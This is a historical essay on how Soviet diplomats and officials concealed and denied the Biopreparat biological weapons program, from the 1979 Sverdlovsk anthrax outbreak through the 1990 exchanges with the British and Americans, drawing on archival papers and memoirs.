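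The Foreign Ministry won partly because the others needed Gromyko's signature, which is how it found out about the deal, and partly because the Defense Ministry and the KGB usually agreed with it about proliferation, as Timerbaev says, although their leaders had signed this particular paper. But on biological weapons the Defense Ministry was the violator, and it could run its institutes without Gromyko's signature.

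### Did biological weapons come before the Fives?

There is little evidence on this question. The Big Five commission existed to supervise negotiations. After signing the BWC in 1972, the Soviet Union had no continuing talks on biological weapons like those it had on missiles, so the commission had no obvious occasion to discuss the subject.

In the arms control files that Porfirenko lists, the first document with biological weapons in its title is a draft of instructions for talks with the Americans, dated January 10, 1990. A paper on the cause of the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk follows a day later. Chemical weapons, which the Soviet Union was openly negotiating about, appear in the files from 1975 on, and by 1987 they had their own interdepartmental working group.

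A list of titles can't settle the question. Officials called the program "Special Problems" in writing, so a file could be about it even if the title didn't mention it. Katayev also kept much less material from the 1970s than from the late 1980s. The most likely reading is that Foreign Ministry officials sat on these bodies for most of two decades with colleagues from the institutions that ran the program, and that the program wasn't on the agenda.

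### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The closest parallel to the biological case is a radar station. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the defenses that the Soviet Union and the United States could build against each other's missiles. A large radar deep inside a country could help guide a nationwide defense, so Article VI allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of the country, facing outward. In 1983 American satellites detected the Soviet Union building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia, that faced across Soviet territory. Moscow said the station would track objects in space, which the treaty allowed.

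Soviet diplomats had to defend this story while accusing the United States of planning to break the same treaty. President Reagan wanted to test missile defenses in space, and the Soviet delegation insisted on keeping to the ABM Treaty exactly as the two countries had signed it in 1972. Nazarkin recalls repeating that line "in a robotic fashion" on a tour of American laboratories.

Eduard Shevardnadze, who had replaced Gromyko as foreign minister in 1985, conceded the violation in a speech to the Soviet parliament on October 23, 1989. He said the government had spent four years looking into the station and that the country's leaders hadn't learned the whole truth right away.

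He didn't say when they learned it, who had kept it from them, or what Brezhnev's Politburo had known when the work began. Four years before the speech was 1985, when he and Gorbachev took office, so his statement protected the new leaders by leaving the blame with their predecessors.

Katayev's files cast doubt on the claim that Soviet leaders were slow to discover the truth about the radar. Reagan wrote to Gorbachev about it in August 1986. In April 1987 the Central Committee adopted a resolution on ways of dismissing American accusations about the ABM Treaty and SALT II, and another that November dealt with the "so-called 'violation'" of the ABM Treaty. The resolution to dismantle the radar dates from March 1990. The files give only the titles of these resolutions, which don't show whether the men who approved the denials knew they were false. But by 1987 the leaders had certainly heard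 the charge, and they could have checked the most important part of it with a map and a copy of the treaty.

In both the radar case and the biological one, the military side of the state broke a treaty, the government had a peaceful cover story, and diplomats repeated it abroad for years. The main difference is that American satellites could photograph the radar, so Shevardnadze was admitting to something the other side had been able to see for six years. A weapons laboratory looked much like a vaccine laboratory from above, so nobody could have put the same pressure on him over Biopreparat with photographs alone.

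### How far to believe the diplomats

Retired diplomats have a reason to say they didn't know, because then any false assurance they gave was an honest mistake. Dobrynin was also speaking in 1994 to Americans he had dealt with for years, and he was joking some of the time. He told a story about officers explaining to Gromyko how a missile flies without a propeller, and he admitted exaggerating how simple Soviet diplomacy had been.

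Zbigniew Brzezinski, who had been Carter's national security adviser, didn't accept the excuse in at least one case. Gromyko had told Carter in person that the Soviet general in Ethiopia was a myth, while American intelligence had the names of the senior officers there. Dobrynin answered that Gromyko may well not have known the commander's name. When Brzezinski pressed him, Dobrynin conceded that if Gromyko was denying it in general, "he was not saying the truth".

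The Soviet participants also disagreed with one another. One said that the people preparing for the talks knew roughly when new weapons would reach testing and took this into account in the Soviet position. Sergei Tarasenko, a former Foreign Ministry official, had said there was no planning at all. Dobrynin said the truth was somewhere in between. These accounts don't really conflict on what the diplomats knew, since officers could have allowed for future weapons in a negotiating position without describing them to the diplomat who presented it. Dobrynin himself made an exception for the times when the ministry helped work out strategy for the talks, and he praised how diplomats, officers and KGB men cooperated in Geneva.

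The main claim is still believable, partly because it also comes from someone who had no reason to make excuses for Soviet diplomats. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, told the same conference that "very tight compartmentalization" had kept the Foreign Ministry away from weapons programs and had damaged Soviet policy as a whole.

Some diplomats may have known more than the ministry generally did. Dobrynin's friends on the General Staff told him things he wasn't supposed to know, and other diplomats also had friends who could have done the same.

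## How did Soviet diplomats deny the program before 1990?

On June 24, 1975, three months after the BWC took effect, a Soviet representative told the disarmament committee in Geneva that his country had none of the germs, toxins, weapons or delivery equipment that Article I covers. Biopreparat was then just over a year old. Nobody has established whether he knew his statement was false. The Foreign Ministry was still relying on that statement five years later, when American diplomats asked why dozens of people had died of anthrax near a military laboratory.

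### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

Anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock. People can catch it from infected meat, but breathing in the spores causes a different and deadlier illness. In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city of 1.2 million about 850 miles from Moscow. The city was closed to foreigners. Compound 19, a military base in the south of the city, housed one of the Defense Ministry's biological institutes.

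The Soviet authorities seized doctors' records and blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat, according to Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*. Even Boris Yeltsin, the region's Communist Party chief, first heard a cover story. He recalled in 1992 that the official conclusion had blamed a dog for carrying the disease, and that the KGB later admitted a military project was the cause. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reproduces his remarks and many of the American intelligence reports on the outbreak.

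In October 1979, a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt published the first brief report in the West. The CIA heard a similar rumor from a Soviet émigré that month, but thought the evidence too weak to link the deaths to an illegal weapons store. More detailed stories followed early in 1980, and analysts went back over satellite photographs and intercepted signals from spring 1979. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and signs that Dmitry Ustinov, the defense minister, had visited the city.

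American agencies set out their joint view in March 1980 in the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*. All but the State Department thought it highly probable that the base still housed an active biological weapons program. The State Department agreed that the accident pointed to weapons stocks, but thought there wasn't enough evidence of current production. The committee also considered innocent explanations, such as a vaccine project gone wrong, and decided that none fitted.

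### The Foreign Ministry's answer

The BWC's first review conference ran in Geneva from March 3 to 21, 1980, according to UNODA. On March 17 the American ambassador in Moscow, Thomas Watson, raised the outbreak with Georgy Kornienko, Gromyko's deputy. At about the same time, a State Department spokesman told the press of "disturbing indications" that Moscow had violated the treaty, according to Time's *Infected meat or a weapon*.

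Viktor Komplektov, who headed the Foreign Ministry's USA department, delivered the reply on March 20, the day before the conference closed. The U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1980) contains a translation. Komplektov began by saying that the ministry "is instructed to state the following". He rejected any doubt about Soviet compliance, cited the statement of June 1975, and added that the "appropriate" state institutions, which he didn't name, guaranteed that the country observed the convention.

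He admitted that there had been anthrax in the Sverdlovsk area but called it an ordinary outbreak among animals. He said people had caught the intestinal form of the disease by eating meat from cattle sold without the required veterinary checks. According to him, the press had printed warnings and there had been no quarantine of any kind, though American intelligence believed there had been one. He said the outbreak had nothing to do with the BWC and that someone was trying to cast doubt on the treaty while its members were meeting.

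Komplektov's statement mentioned neither the military laboratory that the Americans suspected nor the number of deaths. His opening words may have been only a diplomatic formula, but they were accurate if the ministry was passing on an answer it had no way to check. Who drafted the text is unknown.

At the end of the meeting, Komplektov complained to the American diplomat that everything the ambassador had said on March 17 had appeared in the press within 24 hours. He took this as support for his charge about American motives. Four days later the Soviet news agency TASS repeated the charge in an article called "A Germ of Lying".

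The United States replied on March 28 that it wasn't satisfied with the meat story, and proposed confidential talks between the two countries' medical, public health and veterinary specialists. Moscow kept to its story and didn't let investigators into Sverdlovsk.

That spring, a Soviet microbiology journal and the newspaper Izvestia each printed an account of the outbreak. Martin Kaplan read both. He was a microbiologist and the director-general of the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from East and West discussed arms control. On June 30, 1980, he wrote to Viktor Issraelyan, the head of the Soviet disarmament delegation in Geneva, and listed the facts missing from the accounts (Pugwash 1980). He asked how many people had fallen ill and when, what their symptoms and laboratory results were, what they had eaten, which vaccines and drugs doctors had used, and in which parts of the city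 the victims had lived and worked. He offered to chair a private, unpublicized meeting of scientists to go over the answers.

### What the field study settled

Outsiders didn't learn most of these facts for another twelve years. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, took a team to Sverdlovsk in June 1992 and again in August 1993. The authorities gave the team a list of 68 people who had died. It interviewed relatives and friends to find out where each victim had been during the day in early April 1979, marked the places on a map, and compared the map with wind records.

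The victims' daytime locations formed a clear pattern, although their homes did not. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin, Hugh-Jones and colleagues, 1994) reports that most of the victims had worked or lived in a narrow zone from the military base to the southern city limit. The zone ran parallel to the northerly wind that blew shortly before the outbreak, and livestock had died farther south along the same line. At least 18 of the dead had worked at one ceramics factory south of the base.

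Bad meat would not have spread through the city in the direction of the wind. The team also examined autopsy slides, which showed the characteristic signs of inhaled anthrax. Komplektov had told the Americans that the victims had intestinal anthrax.

The study also corrected an error by American intelligence analysts, who had assumed that inhaled anthrax kills quickly. Because people kept dying for nearly two months, the analysts had supposed that the later victims ate meat from animals infected by the cloud. Forgotten studies from the 1950s indicated that inhaled spores can take weeks to cause symptoms, so a single release could account for the late deaths too.

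The study couldn't establish the purpose of the work at Compound 19. Meselson's team estimated that the base had released between a few milligrams and a gram of spores, an amount that could have come from lawful defensive research. American weapons specialists thought this absurdly low and argued that the release was measured in pounds. The evidence of a treaty violation comes mainly from people inside the Soviet system. Yeltsin told President George Bush in February 1992 that the American accusations were right, and Alibek has said that the base was producing anthrax on an industrial scale. According to accounts that Wampler and Blanton summarize, the accident happened because maintenance workers hadn't replaced a filter.

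### The doctors' version

The meat story became more persuasive when doctors told it. In 1986 Kaplan approached Issraelyan again, this time to ask whether Meselson could visit the Soviet Union to inquire about the outbreak. Meselson (1986) recounts in *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* that Kaplan made the request on July 7 and that the Soviet embassy in Washington telephoned with an invitation on August 23. In Moscow, Meselson met health officials who had dealt with the outbreak.

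The BWC's second review conference opened in Geneva the next month. A Soviet speaker named Antonov gave the delegates the fullest account of Sverdlovsk they had yet heard from the Soviet side. The Soviet delegation also proposed legally binding measures to strengthen verification and offered to declare the country's hazardous laboratories.

In October a delegation of American scientists came to Moscow. Their hosts were at Ovchinnikov's institute, though Ovchinnikov was abroad. According to the U.S. National Academy of Sciences (1986), V. I. Ustinov, a Foreign Ministry official who had been at the conference, said the Soviet side was surprised by Washington's negative response to its verification proposals. Then Vladimir Nikiforov, the physician whom the Health Ministry had sent to treat the Sverdlovsk victims, lectured for two hours and showed autopsy slides. He and an assistant, Dr. Yampolskaya,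 answered questions for another two hours.

The Soviet scientists at the meeting listened with as much interest as the Americans. Several said privately that nobody had briefed them on Sverdlovsk until they were preparing for it. Schvedkov, a political scientist in their delegation, said he didn't think anyone was violating the convention. The American note-taker was impressed that most of the Soviet delegates were serious scientists "rather than political types". Joshua Lederberg, who led the American group, hoped that Nikiforov's evidence would end a "needless" dispute between the two countries.

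Someone named Olga Yampolskaya co-wrote the 1994 study that disproved the meat story. The record of the 1986 meeting does not make clear whether Nikiforov and his assistant believed what they told the Americans.

The United States asked for the report that a Soviet official had mentioned at the review conference, and early in 1987 it received an official account of only two and a half pages. In April 1988, at Meselson's invitation, three Soviet health officials gave far more detailed talks in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. They included Nikiforov and Pyotr Burgasov, a retired deputy health minister who had been responsible for the public health response in 1979.

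The CIA reviewed the new version in May and called it a fabrication. To explain why so many of the dead were men, the visitors had said that the man of the house always got the biggest portion of meat, and that drinking had left many men with ulcers or gastritis, which made them easier to infect.

American diplomats objected to how the Soviets gave their account as well as to what it said. In July 1988 the U.S. State Department's *Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (1988) instructed the Moscow embassy to complain that the Soviet government had told private scientists more than it had told the American government. Moscow benefited from this arrangement because an official report would have committed the government and invited official questions, whereas the hosts of a medical lecture had no right to demand anything.

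The Soviet military also preferred to go through medical channels. In January 1988 Meselson asked a colonel named Gonzha, who said he was a member of the Soviet disarmament delegation, about visiting Sverdlovsk. According to the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *Discussions on 1979 Sverdlovsk "Anthrax" Incident* (1988), Gonzha advised him to arrange the trip through the Health Ministry, not the Defense Ministry. When Meselson pointed out that the Defense Ministry ran the site he wanted to see, Gonzha said that any visit would have to be reciprocal, but agreed to pass on the request.

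### The first declarations

In October 1987 the Soviet Union sent the UN its first declaration of biological facilities under the confidence-building measures agreed at the 1986 conference. It listed two military institutes that supposedly specialized in biological defense. One was in Leningrad. The other, the Scientific Research Institute for Microbiology, had branches in Kirov, Sverdlovsk, Zagorsk and Aralsk.

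The Defense Ministry's weapons institutes were in Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk, and the test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island was called Aralsk-7. In its declaration to the UN, the Soviet government had therefore given other governments a fairly good list of its military program's sites but lied about their purpose, repeating the closed legend.

The State Department noticed Sverdlovsk on the list and asked whether the branch there was in or near Compound 19. The declaration gave a street address, but the Americans couldn't visit the city to check it. On July 8, 1988, an American diplomat took the question to two Foreign Ministry officials, Androsov and Zvezdin. According to the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (1988), Androsov asked whether this was an official request, since it hadn't come as a diplomatic note. When told it was official, he said he would pass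 it to the appropriate people.

The Soviet side answered in August and in December corrected what it had said about the location. The following May, the United States was still asking for clarification, this time through Sergei Kislyak, a first secretary at the Soviet embassy in Washington. Kislyak said he would send the American points to Moscow, according to the U.S. State Department's *Demarche to Soviets on the Biological Weapons Convention* (1989). By then, the question of where one building stood had been open for ten months. The correction could have been an honest mistake or part of the concealment, but nobody at the Foreign Ministry could settle the matter by looking it up.

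### The Inter-Agency Commission

The "appropriate people" were probably the members of the Inter-Agency Commission, which met at the Foreign Ministry. Alibek joined it in 1988 as Biopreparat's representative. Its official role was to advise the foreign minister on arms control, but Alibek recalls that it spent most of its time answering American complaints about treaty violations, and that by 1989 there were so many that it had to meet almost every month.

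Deputy foreign minister Vladimir Petrovsky chaired the meetings. Representatives of every state organization connected with the biological weapons program attended, including the Fifteenth Directorate, the rest of the Defense Ministry, the VPK, the Academy of Sciences and Biopreparat. They introduced themselves as experts in biological defense. According to Alibek, nobody had officially told Petrovsky or anyone else at the Foreign Ministry that the program existed.

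When an American complaint arrived, the chairman read it out and the experts argued that it was wrong. Once, Nikita Smidovich, a Foreign Ministry department head who sometimes took Petrovsky's place, said that the Americans suspected a weapons plant at Omutninsk, in the Kirov region. General Valentin Yevstigneyev of the Fifteenth Directorate replied that the only facilities in Kirov were for developing vaccines. Alibek gave a slightly different answer, that the Omutninsk plant made biological pesticides. Smidovich made it clear that he believed neither of them, but he had no documents to contradict them. The specialists then helped write the reply, and the ministry sent it. Alibek remembers the replies as precise, professional and entirely false.

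When an American diplomat asked the Soviet Foreign Ministry about a weapons laboratory, the people who ran the laboratory supplied the answer. The ministry sent it under its own name, and the answer did not mention any doubts the ministry's officials had.

The same managers also prepared the laboratories to match the answers. Alibek was in charge of getting Biopreparat ready for foreign inspections, which no treaty yet required. By 1988 his staff had written a manual of likely questions, such as what a room was for, with replies that workers had to memorize. A task force with the equivalent of $400,000 drew up plans for an imaginary biodefense plant, so that officials could explain why real buildings had such strict safety barriers. Viktor Popov, who directed the institute where the task force worked, warned in a report that only the most gullible visitor would believe the largest equipment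 was for making pesticides. Alibek, who was then giving diplomats at the Foreign Ministry the pesticide explanation, rejected the report and told Popov to try again.

Alibek is the only source for most of this, and he wrote it ten years later for American readers. His dates are sometimes imprecise, and he had reason to exaggerate the commission's importance. But American records match his account of Smidovich's role and its timing. In May 1988 Smidovich went to the United States with a Soviet Academy of Sciences group to discuss biological arms control, and a Defense Ministry official named Lisov went with him. Yevstigneyev also kept up the denial long after it had any official use. In a 1998 newspaper interview he said that he had once used a computer to analyze three explanations for the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and that the most likely was sabotage intended to discredit the institute.

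Alibek's account can't tell us who wrote the reply that Komplektov delivered in 1980, eight years before Alibek joined the commission.

### The value of an uninformed spokesman

The diplomats' ignorance was useful to the people running the program. A diplomat who believes the official answer doesn't have to pretend, and one who merely hasn't heard otherwise can still repeat it with a clear conscience. He is also less likely to ask his own side awkward questions, because he doesn't know enough to recognize them. If he talks too freely or defects, he has little to reveal.

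There is no evidence that Soviet leaders kept the diplomats ignorant for these reasons. The military also withheld information about legal bombers and missiles, so habit could explain it. But Alibek says the program's managers obviously couldn't tell the diplomats they were taking part in a cover-up, which suggests that by the late 1980s the managers, at least, understood the advantage of the diplomats' ignorance.

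The benefit to credibility was small with the American government, where it mattered most. Washington rejected Komplektov's March 1980 denial eight days after he made it. Britain agreed that August to hold talks with the Americans about Sverdlovsk. In 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* publicly accused Moscow of keeping an offensive program in violation of the BWC. American analysts were relying on satellite photographs, intercepts and émigrés, and a Soviet diplomat's manner was unlikely to outweigh that evidence.

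A U.S. Army report of October 1981 gave a more cautious version of the intelligence committee's finding. It still considered it highly probable that the Soviets had some anthrax for use as a weapon, but now called an active program at Sverdlovsk only "possible". The report does not connect this change with the Soviet denials.

People outside government were much more willing to believe the denials. In New Scientist, Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biochemist in London, questioned the story of a military accident. *Russian germ war fiasco* (Medvedev, 1980) pointed out that the British magazine Now! had mistakenly described an open research center near Novosibirsk as a closed town. Meselson told the American embassy in early 1988 that the Soviet explanation was completely plausible, but that whether it was truthful was a separate question. The next year he testified to the Senate that the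 evidence supported it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Approach to Compliance with the CBW Treaties* (1988) called the American evidence on Sverdlovsk "largely discredited".

The Reagan administration had made this easier by also accusing the Soviet Union of supplying a toxin called yellow rain for use in Southeast Asia. Scientists, including Meselson, found that charge unsupported, which gave people reason to be careful with other American accusations. Still, the most persuasive witnesses for the Soviet side were doctors with autopsy slides, and scientists such as those at the October 1986 meeting, who had only just learned of the outbreak. The diplomats mostly carried invitations and requests between these witnesses and the Americans.

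The evidence is mixed on whether uninformed officials ask fewer questions. Smidovich was suspicious and asked a direct question, but he got no useful answer, and his suspicion didn't protect the treaty. He had no clearance to see the files, which helped the program more than any lack of curiosity did, and everyone he questioned had an interest in lying to him.

The denials also helped keep the argument focused on a single accident. At the October 1986 meeting, the American political scientist John Steinbruner said that only one past incident needed clearing up and that the two sides had begun to do so. The program had dozens of sites at the time. American intelligence suspected much more than one accident, but Wampler and Blanton note that even its public accusations understated the program. Washington could keep asking questions under the BWC's consultation article, and the Foreign Ministry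 could keep passing them to the commission.

Western governments did not learn what Biopreparat really was until Pasechnik told them. Soviet diplomats were the least likely to leak the program's secrets, because few people at the Foreign Ministry knew even half as much as he did.

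## What happened when the Foreign Ministry proposed saying more in 1990?

Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in late October 1989, during a business trip abroad. He had spent more than a decade building and running a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. In his first interview, published as *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (Urban 1993), he said he left out of "disgust" with the work. Nobody had told him directly what his institute was for, but he worked it out from top-secret papers he received as director. He did not learn that the program broke a treaty until after he had defected.

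British officials debriefed him for several months and quietly shared the results with the Americans. His former superiors in Moscow knew how much he could reveal and began preparing for questions. The questions didn't come right away. President Bush didn't mention biological weapons when he met Gorbachev at Malta on December 2 and 3, 1989.

Historians can read some of what Soviet officials wrote to one another over the next eight months because Vitaly Katayev, the Central Committee official who helped organize the Little Five, kept the papers. The American journalist David Hoffman (2010) published eight of them in English translation in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*. Such records are rare, because the military's own files were still classified when Zilinskas wrote in 2016. The eight papers all come from Katayev's collection, so they may leave out replies he never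 saw.

### The note of December 1989

The earliest of the eight is a draft reference note on the Sverdlovsk outbreak, dated December 19, 1989. People abroad and in the Soviet Union were still asking what had caused it. According to the note, senior officials had discussed how to respond and decided to keep blaming natural causes. The note also contains a hint that the military compound might have been connected to the deaths.

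Whoever drafted it therefore doubted the official story while recording a decision to keep telling it. The Foreign Ministry tried to change the policy only seventeen days after that decision.

### Six days in January

On January 5, 1990, the Foreign Ministry circulated a draft Central Committee resolution to 15 people. The draft proposed that Soviet diplomats tell the West that their government was investigating the accident at Sverdlovsk. It also suggested exchanging some information with the United States about the outbreak and other biological weapons issues.

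Katayev's files also contain a draft resolution dated January 10. Porfirenko lists it as instructions for a Soviet delegation that was to discuss the biological weapons ban with the Americans. It is probably the ministry's draft or a later version of it. If so, the ministry was using the normal procedure for arms talks, which required the other institutions to agree.

The proposal was modest. It would not have revealed that Biopreparat made weapons, and Moscow could have investigated for years without admitting anything more. But diplomats who said that Moscow was investigating an accident in Sverdlovsk would have conceded that one had happened, after the Soviet Union had spent ten years blaming the illnesses there on bad meat.

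The defense minister, Dmitry Yazov, objected strongly on January 10. He wrote that no accident had happened at the military compound. He also opposed any exchange with the Americans because it would contradict all earlier Soviet statements that the country had never had biological weapons.

Yazov's first point was false, and other Soviet officials soon said so in writing. Ryabkov and Revin (1991), in a note from the office of the state adviser on ecology and health, concluded that the Defense Ministry's activities had caused the outbreak and that the official version was untrue. They based this partly on documents from the military prosecutor's office.

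Yazov's second point comes close to a confession, because exchanging information can contradict a denial only if the information shows that the denial was false. The Foreign Ministry itself had told other governments in 1975 and 1980 that the country was complying with the treaty, and now the defense minister was citing such statements as the reason the ministry couldn't say anything different.

The ministry gave way the next day. Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister who had led Soviet delegations at the nuclear arms talks, wrote on January 11 that the draft had contained "unfortunate ambiguous wording", which the ministry removed.

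Karpov's explanation treated a policy disagreement as a drafting mistake, which let him retreat without discussing whether Yazov was right. Yazov probably had not convinced him, since later that year Karpov told Alibek to his face that another official denial was untrue.

### Who had overruled whom?

The proposal was dropped within a day of Defense Minister Yazov's objection, although he had no authority to give the Foreign Ministry orders. Karpov's minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, was a full member of the Politburo, while Yazov was only a candidate member without a vote. None of the published papers shows Gorbachev or the Politburo settling the dispute.

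He could do this because anyone could stop a draft that needed everyone's agreement. The Foreign Ministry had benefited from the same rule when it held up the nuclear deal with Libya. A veto keeps the existing policy in place, which suited the diplomats in the Libyan case because that policy was to keep nuclear technology at home. But the existing policy on biological weapons was to deny everything, so the Defense Ministry could preserve it just by rejecting the draft.

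Shevardnadze could perhaps have taken the matter to Gorbachev, but that would have meant asking him to reverse a decision that senior officials had made the month before. Nothing in these papers suggests that he did.

Two members of the Central Committee's staff, including Katayev, then wrote a comment on the affair. They said Karpov should not have circulated the draft at all and had "no right to disclose" information about biological weapons.

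The staff members' complaint went further than Yazov's. Yazov had objected to what the ministry wanted to tell foreigners. So far Karpov had only sent a paper to 15 people, presumably all senior Soviet officials, but the staff members treated even that as a disclosure.

This left the Foreign Ministry with no formal way to change the policy. To propose new instructions, it had to send a draft to the other institutions, and if the draft mentioned biological weapons, sending it broke the secrecy rules. A diplomat could still raise the issue privately with someone powerful.

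Katayev and his colleague could not give orders to a deputy foreign minister, but they had influence because they worked on the staff that prepared the Politburo's papers. Katayev had also worked with diplomats in the Little Five for years. He helped run the system that was supposed to give the Foreign Ministry a say in arms control, yet he thought the ministry had no right to raise this subject.

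### The protest of May 14

On May 14, 1990, the British and American ambassadors, Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, delivered a joint démarche in Moscow. They told Soviet officials that their governments had information that the Soviet Union was running a large, secret biological weapons program. Alexander Bessmertnykh, Shevardnadze's first deputy, was one of those officials, and he took detailed notes.

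Later accounts disagree about the date, but the documents support May 14. Hoffman gives that date for the meeting Bessmertnykh recorded, and Porfirenko's catalogue of Katayev's files lists notes of a meeting with both ambassadors under the same date. Leitenberg's count of Western approaches to Soviet leaders also begins in May. However, he told Congress it was mid-March, and his lecture slides, hosted by the University of Maryland (2019), give May 15. *Planning a Plague*, a magazine article from early 1993, puts it in April.

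The slides also name a different recipient, the Foreign Ministry official Grigory Berdennikov. That needn't be a contradiction, because the ambassadors took their protest to more than one person.

As usual, foreign governments addressed the démarche to the Foreign Ministry, and according to the slides, the VPK and Biopreparat wrote the answer. But this charge was harder to dismiss than the old questions about Sverdlovsk, because it concerned the whole program and was based on information from someone who had worked in it.

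### Zaikov's letter

Gorbachev asked Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry, for an explanation. On May 15, one day after the démarche, Zaikov sent Gorbachev and Shevardnadze a three-page typewritten letter. Porfirenko's catalogue lists a report to Gorbachev under that date, probably this letter, though it gives the subject as chemical weapons.

In the letter, Zaikov admitted to the foreign minister that by 1985 the country had developed twelve "recipes", meaning preparations of germs or toxins for use as weapons, along with the means of using them. This contradicted what Soviet diplomats had been saying since 1975.

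But Hoffman calls the letter a very selective account of the program and concludes that Soviet officials were lying to the outside world, to one another, and even to the president. Leitenberg also found disinformation in it. In his summary, Zaikov told Gorbachev that the United States was doing the same thing, although no American offensive program existed in 1990.

Zaikov's false claim may have influenced what Gorbachev told Western leaders. According to the slides, Gorbachev told them over the following months that he would look into the matter, then that his country had no such weapons, and also that he had heard the Americans did. He could have heard about American weapons elsewhere, since the KGB had been making that claim for years, but Zaikov had just told him the same thing in answer to a direct question.

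Gorbachev had asked the man responsible for the arms industry whether that industry was breaking a treaty. These papers contain no record of him also asking anyone without a stake in the answer. Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, received the same letter and was even less able to check it. He isn't among the four men listed in Leitenberg's slides as supposedly knowing everything about the program: Yazov, Zaikov, Gorbachev and Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB.

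### The road to Zagorsk

The American secretary of state, James Baker, was due in Moscow on May 16. On the day Zaikov wrote his letter, he also signed a note on the instructions for the talks, together with Shevardnadze, Yazov, Kryuchkov and two others. The Politburo (1990) approved the instructions the next day.

These instructions were very specific on nuclear weapons. Shevardnadze could accept a limit of 1,200 warheads on mobile long-range missiles, and he was to confirm that the Soviet Union would tear down the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1990 and 1991. The covering note lists chemical weapons among the subjects for discussion but doesn't mention biological weapons, although the ambassadors had delivered their protest only the day before.

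On May 17 Shevardnadze took Baker sightseeing in Zagorsk. The town, 43 miles northeast of the Kremlin, had a famous monastery. It also housed the Defense Ministry's virology institute, one of the program's main military laboratories. The two men rode in Shevardnadze's limousine with two interpreters and no aides.

Baker raised the subject in the car and gave Shevardnadze a short paper on what the United States knew. Shevardnadze replied, as Baker later recalled, that "he didn't think it could be so, but he would check it out."

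Zaikov had written to Shevardnadze about the twelve recipes two days earlier. Shevardnadze may not have read the letter, but that seems unlikely with Baker about to arrive. He may have taken it as an account of something that was already over, in which case the present tense is important. But Hoffman counts him among the leaders who knew about the concealment and took an active part in discussing it.

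The private setting let Baker make the accusation without forcing an immediate official answer. It also suited Shevardnadze, who could promise to look into the matter without anyone from the Defense Ministry or the KGB listening. He still didn't admit anything.

### The denial drafted in Zaikov's office

Bush brought up the program with Gorbachev in a private conversation at Camp David on June 2. In July Baker gave Shevardnadze another paper, this time in Paris. The two ministers were to meet again in Irkutsk on August 1, and Shevardnadze needed a reply to give Baker by then.

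A group of officials wrote Shevardnadze's reply to Baker for him. They met on July 27 and July 30 in Zaikov's office rather than at the Foreign Ministry. Their draft survives as *Comrade Shevardnadze's response to J. Baker's memo* (1990). Its full heading describes Baker's memo as being about "the Soviet biological warfare program", but the text denies that such a program existed.

Shevardnadze was to say that the Soviet Union was currently doing nothing that breached the convention, and then, "We have no biological weapons." The second statement may have been less false than the first, because by August 1990 there may have been few finished weapons left. The leadership had been planning to destroy its stocks since late 1986, because it expected a chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites. The Defense Ministry and Biopreparat kept asking for more time, and destruction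 apparently began only in late 1989.

But the convention also bans developing and producing biological weapons. According to Leitenberg, the leadership never stopped the advanced research or production. Yeltsin's government later admitted that the offensive program had lasted until March 1992. So Shevardnadze's assurance that the country was complying was untrue, even though the group had chosen its tenses carefully.

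The draft also said that the government was considering a law to make violating the convention a crime. The managers of Biopreparat would clearly have risked prosecution under such a law.

It also proposed that the Soviet Union arrange visits to any biological facility named in the American memo. American scientists could work at these facilities, starting that year, and see for themselves that nothing improper was going on. The two countries would also sign an agreement on openness before the treaty's next review conference in September 1991.

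Hoffman also published the final talking points, which differ only slightly from the draft and keep its denial unchanged. They add an assurance that the political leadership had taken special decisions and instructed the authorities to comply strictly. They also replace the draft's closing promise to study American proposals with an offer of joint research on defense against biological weapons. This offer fitted the closed legend well because it presented the institutes as places that worked on defense.

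In January Yazov had refused even a limited exchange of information, but six months later the Soviet government was offering to let Americans into its laboratories, though not because of Karpov's proposal. The most likely reason is that the Americans now had Pasechnik's account and kept asking about it at the highest level. Alibek and his staff had also spent more than two years preparing Biopreparat's buildings and workers for foreign visitors, so the program's managers may have thought they could get through a visit without revealing the program. British and American experts first visited the sites in January 1991, after long negotiations, and left more suspicious than before.

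Shevardnadze seems to have regretted his part in this. In his memoirs he wrote that Baker might have had reason to doubt his honesty over "an unpleasant story I do not intend to tell here", and he added, "Lying is always unproductive." Hoffman takes the story to be the denial in Irkutsk, which fits the description. If Hoffman is right, Shevardnadze knew at the time that he was giving Baker a false answer. He was one of the best-known reformers in the government, but he still delivered what Zaikov's group had written.

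### Why Washington and London kept quiet

By Leitenberg's count, the British and Americans privately raised the program with Soviet leaders as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. In his slides, he sums up their message as "Let's settle quietly."

Their main reason was Gorbachev's weakness. When Baker arrived in May 1990, Matlock described the Soviet leader as "less a man in control than an embattled leader" (National Security Archive, *Washington Camp David Summit 30 Years Ago*, 2020). Lithuania had declared independence in March, and food was running short in Soviet cities. Gorbachev also faced a painful decision on whether to accept a united Germany in NATO. Western leaders wanted his agreement on Germany, long-range missiles and armies in Europe. A public scandal over biological weapons could have put those agreements at risk and helped the hard-liners who wanted him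 gone.

They also had some reason to hope that he would close the program himself if they gave him room. He had already agreed to give up far more important weapons over his generals' objections. Publicity had achieved little. The United States had been making public accusations about Sverdlovsk since 1980, and each time Moscow had blamed contaminated meat.

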